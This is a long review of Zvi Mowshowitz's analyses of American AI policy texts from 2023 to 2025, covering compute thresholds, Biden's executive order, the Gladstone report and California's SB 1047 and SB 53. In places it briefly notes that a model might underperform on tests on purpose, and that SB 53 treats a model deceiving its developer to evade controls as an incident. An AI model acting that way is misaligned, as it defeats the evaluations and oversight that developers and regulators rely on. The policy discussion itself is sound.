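# Zvi Mowshowitz's analyses of AI policy documents and bills, 2023 to 2025

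## Mowshowitz's method, Biden's executive order and the Gladstone report

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who covers artificial intelligence in his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase. He publishes a long weekly update on AI and usually about four other posts a week. He was previously a professional Magic: The Gathering player and a trader. He now considers himself a journalist, but one who works fast, and he warns readers that he cannot check every fact and often makes corrections after publishing.

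Between 2023 and 2025, Mowshowitz published close readings of the main American AI policy texts and of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. In each, he goes through the text section by section, quotes the important passages and says what he thinks each part would do. He eventually labelled these posts RTFB, for "read the bill". The format is useful because much of the public argument about AI policy comes from people who have seen only a summary.

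Two beliefs recur in the posts. Mowshowitz thinks that AI systems smarter than people could well cause human extinction, and that nobody should assume something less capable will keep control of them, because that would be an unnatural outcome. He also thinks governments usually regulate badly. In his view, the best argument against any AI law is that legislators and lobbyists will mangle it, agencies will apply it in ways nobody intended, and later amendments will make it worse. He accepts that argument for most industries but not for the most capable AI models, because doing nothing about them could kill everyone.

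Someone who holds both beliefs wants rules that cover a handful of dangerous models and leave everything else alone. Mowshowitz therefore tends to accept a proposal's structure and argue about its numbers, which are mostly amounts of computation. He calls this "talking price".

### Compute thresholds

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication. Developers train a language model by running text through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word) of text. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives about 8.4 × 10^23 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated 2.1 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4, or 25 times as many.

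A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. It is practical because a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before it starts, and very large runs need so much money and hardware that few companies can attempt them. But computation is only a proxy for capability. As training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable over time.

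Mowshowitz knew of no better tool than monitoring the largest training runs. Critics usually wanted governments to regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves. He replied that once a developer publishes a model's parameters, somebody will do whatever the model makes possible, and that policing every use would take far more surveillance than monitoring a few very large training runs.

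### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and Mowshowitz spent the next day reading it. The order runs to nearly 20,000 words. Section 4.2 had the most force. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security, the economy or public health (Federal Register, 2023).

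These companies had to report their training plans and the security around them, who held the model's parameters and how the parameters were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to behave dangerously. Until official testing guidance existed, the companies also had to report any findings about biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real events and the possibility of self-replication. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

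Pending better definitions from Commerce, the duties applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations;
- any cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second and internal networking faster than 100 gigabits per second.

A cluster at the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second would reach the training threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Mowshowitz quoted this calculation in *On the Executive Order* from a commentator, George Mathew, who added that the same cluster could train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in 52 minutes. Both figures assume that the chips run at their theoretical peak. Real training runs are well below that speed, so 10^26 operations would more realistically take something like a month.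 Lennart Heim, a computing policy researcher, put the cluster threshold at roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 25,000 if their speed is counted more generously, and knew of no publicly confirmed cluster of the larger size.

Section 4.2 did not prohibit anyone from training a model. Mowshowitz wrote that the order "mostly demands a lot of reports, almost entirely from within the government", and that other officials would then write further reports. Besides the duties on developers, he found two provisions with some substance. One eased immigration for people with AI skills, and he wanted the same for every skilled field. The other tightened the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which he thought even people who want AI to advance as fast as possible should welcome.

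Mowshowitz thought the thresholds were well chosen. He had argued beforehand for a number near 10^26 and considered a lower one unreasonable, though he admitted a real risk that 10^26 was too high. He reasoned that a lower threshold would have drawn more opposition and a higher one would have covered too little.

Mowshowitz called the order's definition of AI terrible. The order took it from a 2020 statute, which describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". He asked whether this covered a system that set its own objectives, an image generator such as DALL-E, or an automatic toilet flusher. He had GPT-4 write an alternative and rated it above the official text. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that in March 2024 the OECD revised its own definition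 of AI to cover "explicit or implicit objectives" and to list "content" among the outputs. This supports his criticism to some extent, since the changes cover systems that set their own objectives and image generators. The flaw probably mattered less in the order than he feared, because companies' duties depended on counts of computing operations and hardly at all on the definition of AI.

Mowshowitz found the reporting duties themselves "eminently reasonable", but he also regretted their legal basis. They rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents broad powers over industry for national defence, and he wished presidents would stop using it. Commerce used one of the Act's milder powers, the authority to survey industry.

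Mowshowitz ended by saying he was happy with the order. He wrote that anyone who wanted some AI regulation soon should be glad about it, while anyone who wanted none for many years and was not worried about frontier models (those at or near the most capable level of their time) should be sad. His habit of separating what a text does from whether a given reader should like it makes his posts useful to people who disagree with him.

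### The critics

Many of the hostile reactions were about what the order might lead to. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that it threatened to put AI in a regulatory cage. Critics feared that reporting requirements would be followed by mandatory tests and then licences, and that each step would be hard to reverse. Mowshowitz granted that such things happen all the time and do great damage, but he did not expect it in this case.

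One reader objected that Mowshowitz had described the history of every regulation, and that the bad outcome was "a guarantee". Another asked why people who fear regulation should wait until the rules cause harm, when people who fear AI want action before the danger is visible because by then it may be too late. The comparison is fair, so Mowshowitz's answer has to be that a government can repeal a bad rule, while extinction is irreversible. That answer works only for readers who already think AI might cause extinction.

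Others suspected regulatory capture, with OpenAI and its main rivals using the rules to shut out competitors. The order's text gives little support for this, because a company that can pay for 10^26 operations can also afford to report on them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers who favour openness in AI, were cautiously positive and noted that the threshold stood well above any open project to date.

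Other critics complained that the order did too little. Some campaigners wanted a hard cap on training instead of a duty to report, and at a far lower threshold. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, favoured 10^23 operations. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post feared that companies would falsely reassure the public by saying they were already regulated, when a few extra requirements would not make AI safer in the way they make food safer. Mowshowitz had raised a similar concern, that people might mistake the order for real action and let it crowd out something better.

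### What became of the order

Commerce began collecting information on January 26, 2024, when it sent developers a mandatory survey. In September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). Companies above the thresholds would notify the department every quarter of their plans for the next six months and answer its questions within 30 days. The department expected this to take all respondents a combined total of about 5,000 hours a year.

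In the proposal, Commerce also fixed two details that Mowshowitz's commentators had criticized. One had objected that 100 gigabits per second was slower than the links inside many single machines, and Commerce raised the figure to 300. It also specified that cluster capacity should exclude "sparsity", a way of counting that gives a higher capacity figure and had halved Heim's estimate.

Commerce thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the model threshold of 10^26 was above "all or virtually all models in use". This counts against claims of a crushing burden. It also gives some support to the view that the model threshold was too high, since almost a year after the order it still covered almost no publicly available models.

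The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, the date of the copy used for *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's order and dozens of others through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). That removed the instruction on which the rule was based. A month later, after the duty to report had ended, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates took several times 10^26 operations, making it the first public model clearly over the reporting threshold.

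The AI Safety Institute and the 10^26 figure both outlasted the order. The Commerce Department had set up the institute at about the time Biden signed the order, and in June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on national security and competitiveness. California's legislators used the 10^26 figure in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and in SB 53, which became law in 2025.

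Washington did not keep tightening the rules as the critics had predicted, and within 15 months it had reversed course. The critics can fairly answer that California legislators took up the compute threshold and attached heavier duties to it. A reader who commented early on the order anticipated this better than either camp, telling Mowshowitz that the order mattered most for bringing terms such as "model weights" and "compute threshold" into official language, where later lawmakers could pick them up.

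### The Gladstone report

In March 2024 Gladstone AI, a small American company, published a report that the US State Department had commissioned on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The 284-page report drew on conversations with about 200 people, including some inside the leading AI companies. Gladstone wanted a licensing system with legal force, which Biden's order had left out. A new agency would sort models into four tiers, mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. Models in the lowest tier would be free of special duties, while nobody could train a model in the highest tier for the time being.

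Mowshowitz thought a tier system of this kind the only sane design. His quarrel was over price.

| Tier | Effect | Gladstone's figure | Mowshowitz's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lighter duties, including a capability test | 10^23 | 10^24 |
| 3 | Licence needed; parameters kept secret | 10^24 | 10^25 at the very least, more likely 10^26 |
| 4 | Training forbidden | 10^25 | 10^27 at the lowest, more likely 10^28 |

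A factor of ten or a hundred in the thresholds changes how existing models are classified. At 2.1 × 10^25 operations, GPT-4 would have landed in Tier 4, along with Google's Gemini Ultra. The government would have been forbidding models of a kind that millions of people already used, and it would have had to either withdraw them or leave their makers with a permanent monopoly. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell in Tier 3. Mowshowitz doubted that a leak of its parameters would do much harm and expected it to be mostly irrelevant within a year. He thought that with thresholds this low, the plan would badly damage American competitiveness and push development abroad, mainly to friendly countries such as Britain. He expected his own thresholds to have little effect except on the most powerful future models.

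Mowshowitz thought the proposed controls on publishing AI research went too far. He thought criminal penalties for defying an order to stop were fair if drafted narrowly. He disliked the label "emergency powers" but wanted the government to be able to make a company halt while officials worked out what was going wrong. He also pointed out that the international plan gave China no reason to sign and did not say what would happen if it refused.

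Mowshowitz criticised Gladstone's evidence even though he shared its conclusion. He already believed, as Gladstone reported, that AI companies were racing each other with poor security and no reliable way of controlling the systems they hoped to build. But the report supported its claim that the companies lacked countermeasures against loss of control by citing three of some 200 people interviewed. A sceptic could assume that these three were the most frightened people in the sample, describing their worst fears. Mowshowitz wanted to know what share of those interviewed thought their company was unprepared. When Gladstone cited worried experts against unworried ones, he saw only authorities disagreeing, which gave an undecided reader "nothing useful". He also complained that Gladstone had left out the best objection to its plan, governments' poor record as regulators, and he raised it himself.

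One of the report's authors replied, thanking Mowshowitz for a fair summary but correcting him on the numerical thresholds. These were all examples of how an agency might calculate consistent tiers, not recommendations. The author said the field moved too fast for fixed figures, which was also why Gladstone wanted to give the regulator wide freedom to set them. The report included this warning in several places.

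Mowshowitz conceded the point and was sorry to have missed it, but he kept part of his criticism. He argued that people would see the numbers in isolation and treat them as a proposal, so the warning should appear beside every one of them, and that an example should be a figure its author would actually choose. That seems right as advice, but it does not justify his reading. His main objection had been to numbers that nobody had proposed, and the post's selling point was that he had gone through the document so that others didn't have to.

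No American government has adopted the licensing plan. The Congressional Research Service found in June 2025 that Congress had passed no law giving anyone broad authority over AI development. A year later Trump signed an order on advanced models that lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify using classified tests of their hacking ability, so the threshold now measures capability directly rather than counting operations. Section 3(c) of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out reading the framework as authority for compulsory licensing.

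The administration disclaims licensing in general, but it has used something like Gladstone's emergency power. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic, a leading AI company, to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking capabilities.

### GPT-4-level models in the open

Mowshowitz's argument over price rested partly on a forecast. In March 2024 he wrote that governments would have to accept that models as good as GPT-4 would soon be generally available, and that he saw no practical way to prevent this for long. The forecast came true that July, when Meta released Llama 3.1 as an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run or modify. Its largest version performed at about GPT-4's level and had taken 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, which would have put it in Gladstone's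 forbidden tier. In December the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, also open-weight and stronger than the original GPT-4.

V3 is the more awkward case for compute thresholds, including Mowshowitz's. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual estimate gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a sixth of GPT-4's total. That makes it a Tier 2 model on his scale, far below the point where a developer would need a licence. Readers had warned him that better algorithms would weaken any fixed threshold, and that a legal limit would push researchers to get more out of less computation. He had seen the problem too, and wrote after Biden's order that the 10^26 line might one day have to come down. His thresholds were politically more realistic than Gladstone's, but within nine months they had become a much weaker guide to what a model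 could do.

He did worse on China. In the same post he held that China got almost all its AI abilities from the United States, by spying, training on the outputs of American models, using American open-weight models, which anyone can download, and seeing what was possible. He saw little there that impressed him beyond copying. Part of this has held up. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs, and Trump's 2026 order, in the Federal Register, still makes it policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. But DeepSeek also published training methods that American researchers set about reproducing, and by late 2026 the best open-weight models in the world were Chinese, though they were some months behind the leading American systems. Copying may explain how China stayed close behind, but it explains much less well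 how Chinese companies came to lead in open-weight models. A gap of months also weakens his reassurance that America was far enough ahead to proceed with some caution.

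## California's SB 1047, 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The bill took its threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's order but attached safety duties to it, while the order had only required reports. Mowshowitz read the bill closely in February, May and August. It changed so much between those readings that arguments about one version often don't hold for another.

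### The February version

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it, applied to "covered models". A model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or if developers would expect it to perform about as well as state-of-the-art models on common benchmarks. The performance test would have kept the law from falling behind as training methods improved, but developers could not have told from the amount of computation they used alone whether the law applied to them.

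Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, or come close to one, even after later modifications. A capability was hazardous if it made certain disasters significantly easier to cause:

- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
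- $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- $500 million of damage from an AI acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human;
- other threats of comparable severity.

A developer that made the determination was exempt from most of the other duties. A developer could also make the determination for any model that scored lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that already had one. In *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, Mowshowitz listed ways this could go wrong. A developer could depress its own model's scores, or the developer of the earlier model might have inflated its scores. A model might underperform on purpose, and benchmarks might not measure what makes a model dangerous.

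He still thought the bill was a good start and helpful on balance. He worried mainly that it was weak, writing, "If you want to ignore this law, you probably can." The bill capped fines at 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. He may have underrated the other remedy, since a court could order a company to delete a model that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. He disliked CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, because he saw no reason for the state to run one and the bill gave it no budget.

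### The dispute with Dean Ball

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked in the White House, writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional. In *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, he argued that the bill would effectively outlaw new open-source models. Mowshowitz replied that at least one of the two men was "extremely mistaken" about the text. Ball answered the following week in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, and both turned out to be wrong on at least one point.

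Ball had complained that the bill applied the precautionary principle before a model even existed. Mowshowitz saw no such rule and thought developers who could not show safety in advance had only to wait and certify it after training. Ball replied by quoting the section, which begins "Before initiating training" and lists nine duties, including cybersecurity, the ability to shut the model down, a written safety framework and compliance with "all covered guidance", which included standards that academic and nonprofit experts generally recognised. The ninth required developers not to train at all if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Ball was plainly right. Mowshowitz's mistake is odd because he had listed several of these duties earlier in the same post, and by May his summary presented them as conditions for training. Ball had also overreached when he wrote that the principle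 would apply to "all AI development", since the bill imposed no duties on developers of ordinary models.

Ball and Mowshowitz also disagreed about perjury, and Mowshowitz's position was closer to the bill's text. A developer had to certify the basis for its safety determination under penalty of perjury, and Ball wrote that anyone whose determination proved wrong would risk four years in jail. He complained, fairly, that Mowshowitz had left this provision out. But as Ball noted, perjury usually requires a knowing falsehood, and the bill dealt with bad determinations separately, by holding a developer that relied on an unreasonable one to all the ordinary duties.

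The statistics Mowshowitz later offered in support are weaker evidence than they appear. In May, he cited 300 to 400 federal perjury prosecutions a year, and nine California convictions in 2022 for perjury, contempt and intimidation combined, none of them in the Northern District. The Northern District is a federal court district, but a false certificate under SB 1047 would have been a state crime.

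These points reflected a disagreement about how to read a bill. Mowshowitz accused critics of assuming that officials would enforce every word, and said that if a country enforced all its laws that way, everyone would be in jail within a week. Ball knew of no other practical way to analyse a proposed law. He pointed out that regulators do apply nuclear rules as written, and that agencies often interpret old statutes as broadly as they can. If enforcement is discretionary, its effects depend on who has the discretion, and a young company may not survive the litigation that settles what a law means.

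The bill's text supports Ball here. It left "relevant threshold" undefined and required courts to construe the act "liberally" to achieve its purposes, which invites broad readings. Neither man kept entirely to his own rule, though. Ball skipped the bill's broad definition of AI because he expected courts to narrow it, and Mowshowitz's general case against regulation is that agencies apply laws in ways nobody intended.

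The dispute over open-weight models had the highest stakes. Mowshowitz counted at most three existing models that might qualify (GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Claude), all closed, and expected only companies such as Meta and the French developer Mistral to have to worry soon. Anyone who modified an existing model was exempt. Ball conceded that he should have written "new open-source foundation models", but replied that he was concerned with future models. Open models had already caught up with GPT-3.5, and he saw no reason for them to stop short of GPT-4. He added that Mistral was less than a year old and probably had fewer than 50 employees. He argued that the freedom to modify open models would matter little if nobody could release new ones, and that a developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot stop users from removing its safeguards.

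Mowshowitz was right about the models of February 2024, but Ball correctly predicted where the performance test would lead. Developers could still release a covered open model after ruling out hazardous capabilities, which the bill defined more narrowly than Ball's main example suggested. Ball had prompted GPT-4 to write a phishing email for an imaginary attack on a water plant. The bill counted only harms that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model, and weaker models could also write such emails.

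### The derivative-model flaw

In May, as opposition grew, Mowshowitz wrote *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047* (2024) to try to answer every objection he could find. He dismissed many of them as misreadings but accepted one as a real flaw. The bill made the original developer responsible for derivative models and set no limit on how much training somebody else could add. In his example, Meta releases Llama-3 400B and a company called Acme trains it with another 10^27 operations, reaching the level of a future GPT-5. Acme would have no obligations under the bill, and Meta would be responsible for Acme's model. Mowshowitz had missed this loophole in February, when he told anyone building on an existing model "you're fine, that's it".

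Mowshowitz thought courts would never allow such a result but wanted the clause fixed anyway. Responsibility would move to whoever added 25% of the original training compute or 10^26 operations, whichever was lower. For Llama 3.1 405B, the model Meta eventually released, 25% is about 9.5 × 10^24 operations. The 10^26 threshold would be the lower one only if the original model had taken more than 4 × 10^26 operations to train.

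His second change was to the baseline for judging harm. The bill's test was whether a disaster would have been significantly harder to cause without any covered model. Once such models were in everyday use, even a criminal's use of one to run a payroll could meet that test. Mowshowitz wanted the comparison to be with a world where the criminal still had the covered models known to be safe. If one of those would have worked just as well, either both models had a hazardous capability or neither did.

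The legislature adopted the 25% rule in June, without the 10^26 alternative. Mowshowitz called it "The Big Fix" in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024), whose title gives his view of the June amendments as a whole. By July, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), the bill instead used a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25, which is 30% of 10^26. The match does not prove that Mowshowitz influenced the bill, since Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who supported it, had made a similar suggestion.

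| Mowshowitz's proposal in May | What the legislature did |
|---|---|
| Shift responsibility at 25% of the original compute or 10^26 operations, whichever is lower | Adopted 25% in June, then replaced it with 3 × 10^25 and added a $10 million minimum in August |
| Compare harm with what safe covered models would allow | Chose a different test, excluding harms from information that ordinary people could get from sources other than covered models |
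| Index the $500 million harm figure to inflation | Adopted, starting in 2026 |
| Clarify the "similar performance" test | Dropped the test altogether |
| Specify that "other threats" must be acute and concentrated | Kept a general clause for other grave harms of comparable severity |

Mowshowitz's analysis reached people who would not have read the bill themselves. *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, began with distrust of anything the California senate might pass, then reported his finding that SB 1047 was "actually a pretty good bill".

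### The August version

Wiener amended the bill heavily on August 15, largely along the lines Anthropic had suggested. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to Tech Policy Press.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) defined a covered model as one that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, at market prices for cloud computing. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became responsible for the result. From 2027, a state agency could change the operation counts but could adjust the dollar amounts only for inflation, so it could not have extended the law to models that were cheap to train.

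The bill required developers of models above these thresholds to write a safety framework before training, publish it with redactions and follow it. They had to guard the model against theft and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. Before release they had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026 an independent auditor would check their compliance every year.

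SB 1047 would mainly have required developers to take reasonable care, the ordinary test for negligence. Mowshowitz explained in *Guide to SB 1047* (2024) that a court applies this test by asking what a prudent person would have done and weighing the burden of precautions against the risk, so developers would not have had to prove a model safe. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety framework and whether the developer had followed it, but neither factor alone would have decided the case.

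The state Attorney General would enforce the law. The August amendments removed the perjury clause and a proposed regulatory division, and they limited the large fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. A first fine could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute, or about $10 million for a model just above the bill's coverage threshold. Mowshowitz found it "rather scary" to reserve serious fines until after a catastrophe. The final text made injunctions easier to seek, at least formally, by dropping the February version's requirement of harm or an imminent threat.

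Mowshowitz called the final bill "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". He argued that a careless developer whose model caused a disaster would already face ruinous lawsuits, so the bill mainly added transparency. The public could see each company's plans and test results and object before anything went wrong. This is a fair account of the bill, but his verdict also predicts that no later light-touch bill will be as good.

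Mowshowitz told readers that the original developer stayed responsible for any fine-tuning below $10 million, but the text that passed does not match this. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, a copy cheaply fine-tuned to remove its safeguards was neither a covered model nor a derivative of one. This was probably a drafting error, and a court might well have corrected it, though only by departing from the text. Developers' tests still had to consider later modifications of every kind.

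Mowshowitz himself relied on the bill's wording when it suited his case. When a reader of the guide feared that a governor could stretch "other grave harms" to cover political misinformation, Mowshowitz answered that the courts would hold the state to the law's text, and that he would happily bet on it.

### Two later open-weight models

Two open-weight models released later in 2024 can be used to test whether Ball's fear or Mowshowitz's reassurance was justified: Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3.3 × 10^24.

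Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 were both trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so whether the February bill covered them would have depended on their performance. Mowshowitz had named GPT-4 as a model that might qualify on performance. Llama 3.1 405B roughly matched GPT-4, and DeepSeek-V3 surpassed the original version, so both would probably have counted as covered models by his standard. This is not certain, because the state of the art had also advanced and the bill did not clearly set a date for the comparison.

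Ball was right that the February bill would soon have reached open models, including one trained with about a thirtieth of the threshold compute. But the bill may not have kept them off the market. In May, Mowshowitz believed he could give reasonable assurance that every publicly available model, including GPT-4, lacked hazardous capabilities, even assuming that users would get around the safeguards. If so, Meta could probably have given the same assurance for Llama.

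Both models fall below the final bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, so their developers would have had no duties under it, whatever the training had cost. Mowshowitz's reassurance is therefore correct for the August version but not for the February version he was defending at the time. The change also made the bill less protective, because a model stronger than the original GPT-4 would have been exempt from every duty in it.

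### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted the law to consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

Mowshowitz did not believe that Newsom had vetoed the bill for being too narrow. Weeks earlier the governor had warned of its chilling effect, and a broader bill would have had a greater one. Mowshowitz suspected that lobbying, worry about the industry or presidential ambition was behind the veto. He also rejected the idea of regulating AI according to how it is used, as he had before.

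Newsom's point about size was better than Mowshowitz allowed, as DeepSeek-V3 showed within three months. But it is a reason for the law to cover some smaller models as well, and hardly justifies leaving the largest unregulated.

Mowshowitz argued from share prices that the bill had never threatened the industry. On September 17, the bill's chances of becoming law fell from 46% to 20% on the betting site Polymarket, but AI stocks barely moved then or after the veto. This is evidence against predictions that the bill would ruin the industry, though a modest cost to a few very large companies would be hard to detect in a day's trading.

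Mowshowitz expected that if lawmakers did not return to rules based on compute and frontier models, they would regulate particular uses of AI, in the style of the EU's AI Act. He predicted that anyone deploying AI would face an ever-growing list of things to prevent or ensure, often as absolute requirements rather than a duty of reasonable care, with no exemption for open models. He thought these rules would most hurt small companies and academics, whom SB 1047 had left alone, and would do essentially nothing about the risk of extinction. Ball feared use-based rules even more than Mowshowitz did. Mowshowitz also allowed that Newsom might change his position, perhaps because his advisers changed their minds or a much more capable model appeared.

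Mowshowitz was right that legislators in other states were drawn to use-based rules, but too pessimistic about how many of those rules would survive. Colorado's law on high-risk uses such as hiring and lending comes closest to what he described, but the governor signed it in May 2024, before the SB 1047 veto, and legislators postponed it in 2025 before it took effect. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in early 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. Both required reasonable care, whereas Mowshowitz had expected absolute demands. Texas legislators narrowed a broad bill on high-risk uses to a law aimed mainly at people who build or deploy AI intending to cause certain harms.

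In California, Newsom did not take the path Mowshowitz feared on frontier models. He set up a working group on them, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, to carry out its recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the new bill as "much narrower than its predecessor". Like SB 1047, it targeted the developers of the largest models.

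## California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice, 2025

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), his office described the law as "commonsense guardrails" that would build public trust without slowing innovation. Anthropic (2025) had endorsed the bill three weeks earlier, although it would have preferred a federal law.

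The two bills differ mainly in how much they let the developer decide. SB 1047 would have imposed specific safety duties, whereas SB 53, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explains, has only transparency requirements. A developer has to describe its precautions publicly and then follow them.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the developer's own later fine-tuning counts toward that total. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

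SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary posted soon after the signing, gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, autonomously committing serious crimes or cyberattacks, or evading its developer's or user's control.

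The developer has to explain in its framework how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects the model's parameters from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. The law sets almost no minimum standard for any of this. It requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, so one could comply by honestly describing a weak approach. The developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

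With each new frontier model, a large developer publishes a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. For example, theft of a model's parameters counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. One category covers near misses in which a model, outside of testing, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

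SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who work on catastrophic risks for warning the authorities about such a danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on what the company has done about their reports. Only the state Attorney General can seek fines, which can reach $1 million per violation.

Late amendments weakened the bill considerably. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and narrowed the definition of an incident. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

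### Mowshowitz and the critics

Mowshowitz wrote a full guide to SB 1047 but not to SB 53. His post *OpenAI #15* is about how OpenAI treated SB 53's supporters. As part of its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI had subpoenaed Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI was treating unconnected critics as a single conspiracy, and called this paranoid. His criticism of OpenAI's conduct has little bearing on whether SB 53 is a good law.

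His view of laws like SB 53 is clearer in *AI #124*, his weekly post from early July 2025, which discusses a proposal from Anthropic. The company wanted the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and a report on each model, and to protect whistleblowers. Mowshowitz called this "the least you can do" and said it would be nowhere near enough, but that he would be happy to get that far. SB 53 is similar but adds incident reports, so he would probably have judged it a little more favourably.

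In the same post he objected to using revenue to decide which companies to cover. A company such as Safe Superintelligence, which had raised billions of dollars and sold nothing, could train a very powerful model with no revenue. He preferred to count capital spending. SB 53 has the gap he described, so such a company would have to report incidents and protect whistleblowers but would not need a safety framework.

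A critic from the other side, writing in *More on SB 53* in the newsletter Out of Control, also found the thresholds inconsistent, though politically understandable. The critic complained that duties involving third parties were unclear and that employees could easily abuse the whistleblower rules, but accepted that SB 53 was less onerous than SB 1047. The final law partly addresses the whistleblower complaint, because it protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. Other engineers have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but may not cover a danger that is legal.

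### SB 53 in force

In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as "high", and the group argued that under OpenAI's own framework this rating required safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

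The dispute shows a strength and a weakness of SB 53. Outsiders could make a specific accusation because OpenAI had published its framework. But the case depended on the meaning of a document that OpenAI had written and could rewrite, and the Midas Project could not sue the company under SB 53.

Incident reports are harder to judge because they are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first annual, anonymized summary of them until January 2027.

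### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, by 119 votes to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate. Mowshowitz reviewed the text in *RTFB the RAISE Act* and strongly supported the bill, though he thought it insufficient on its own.

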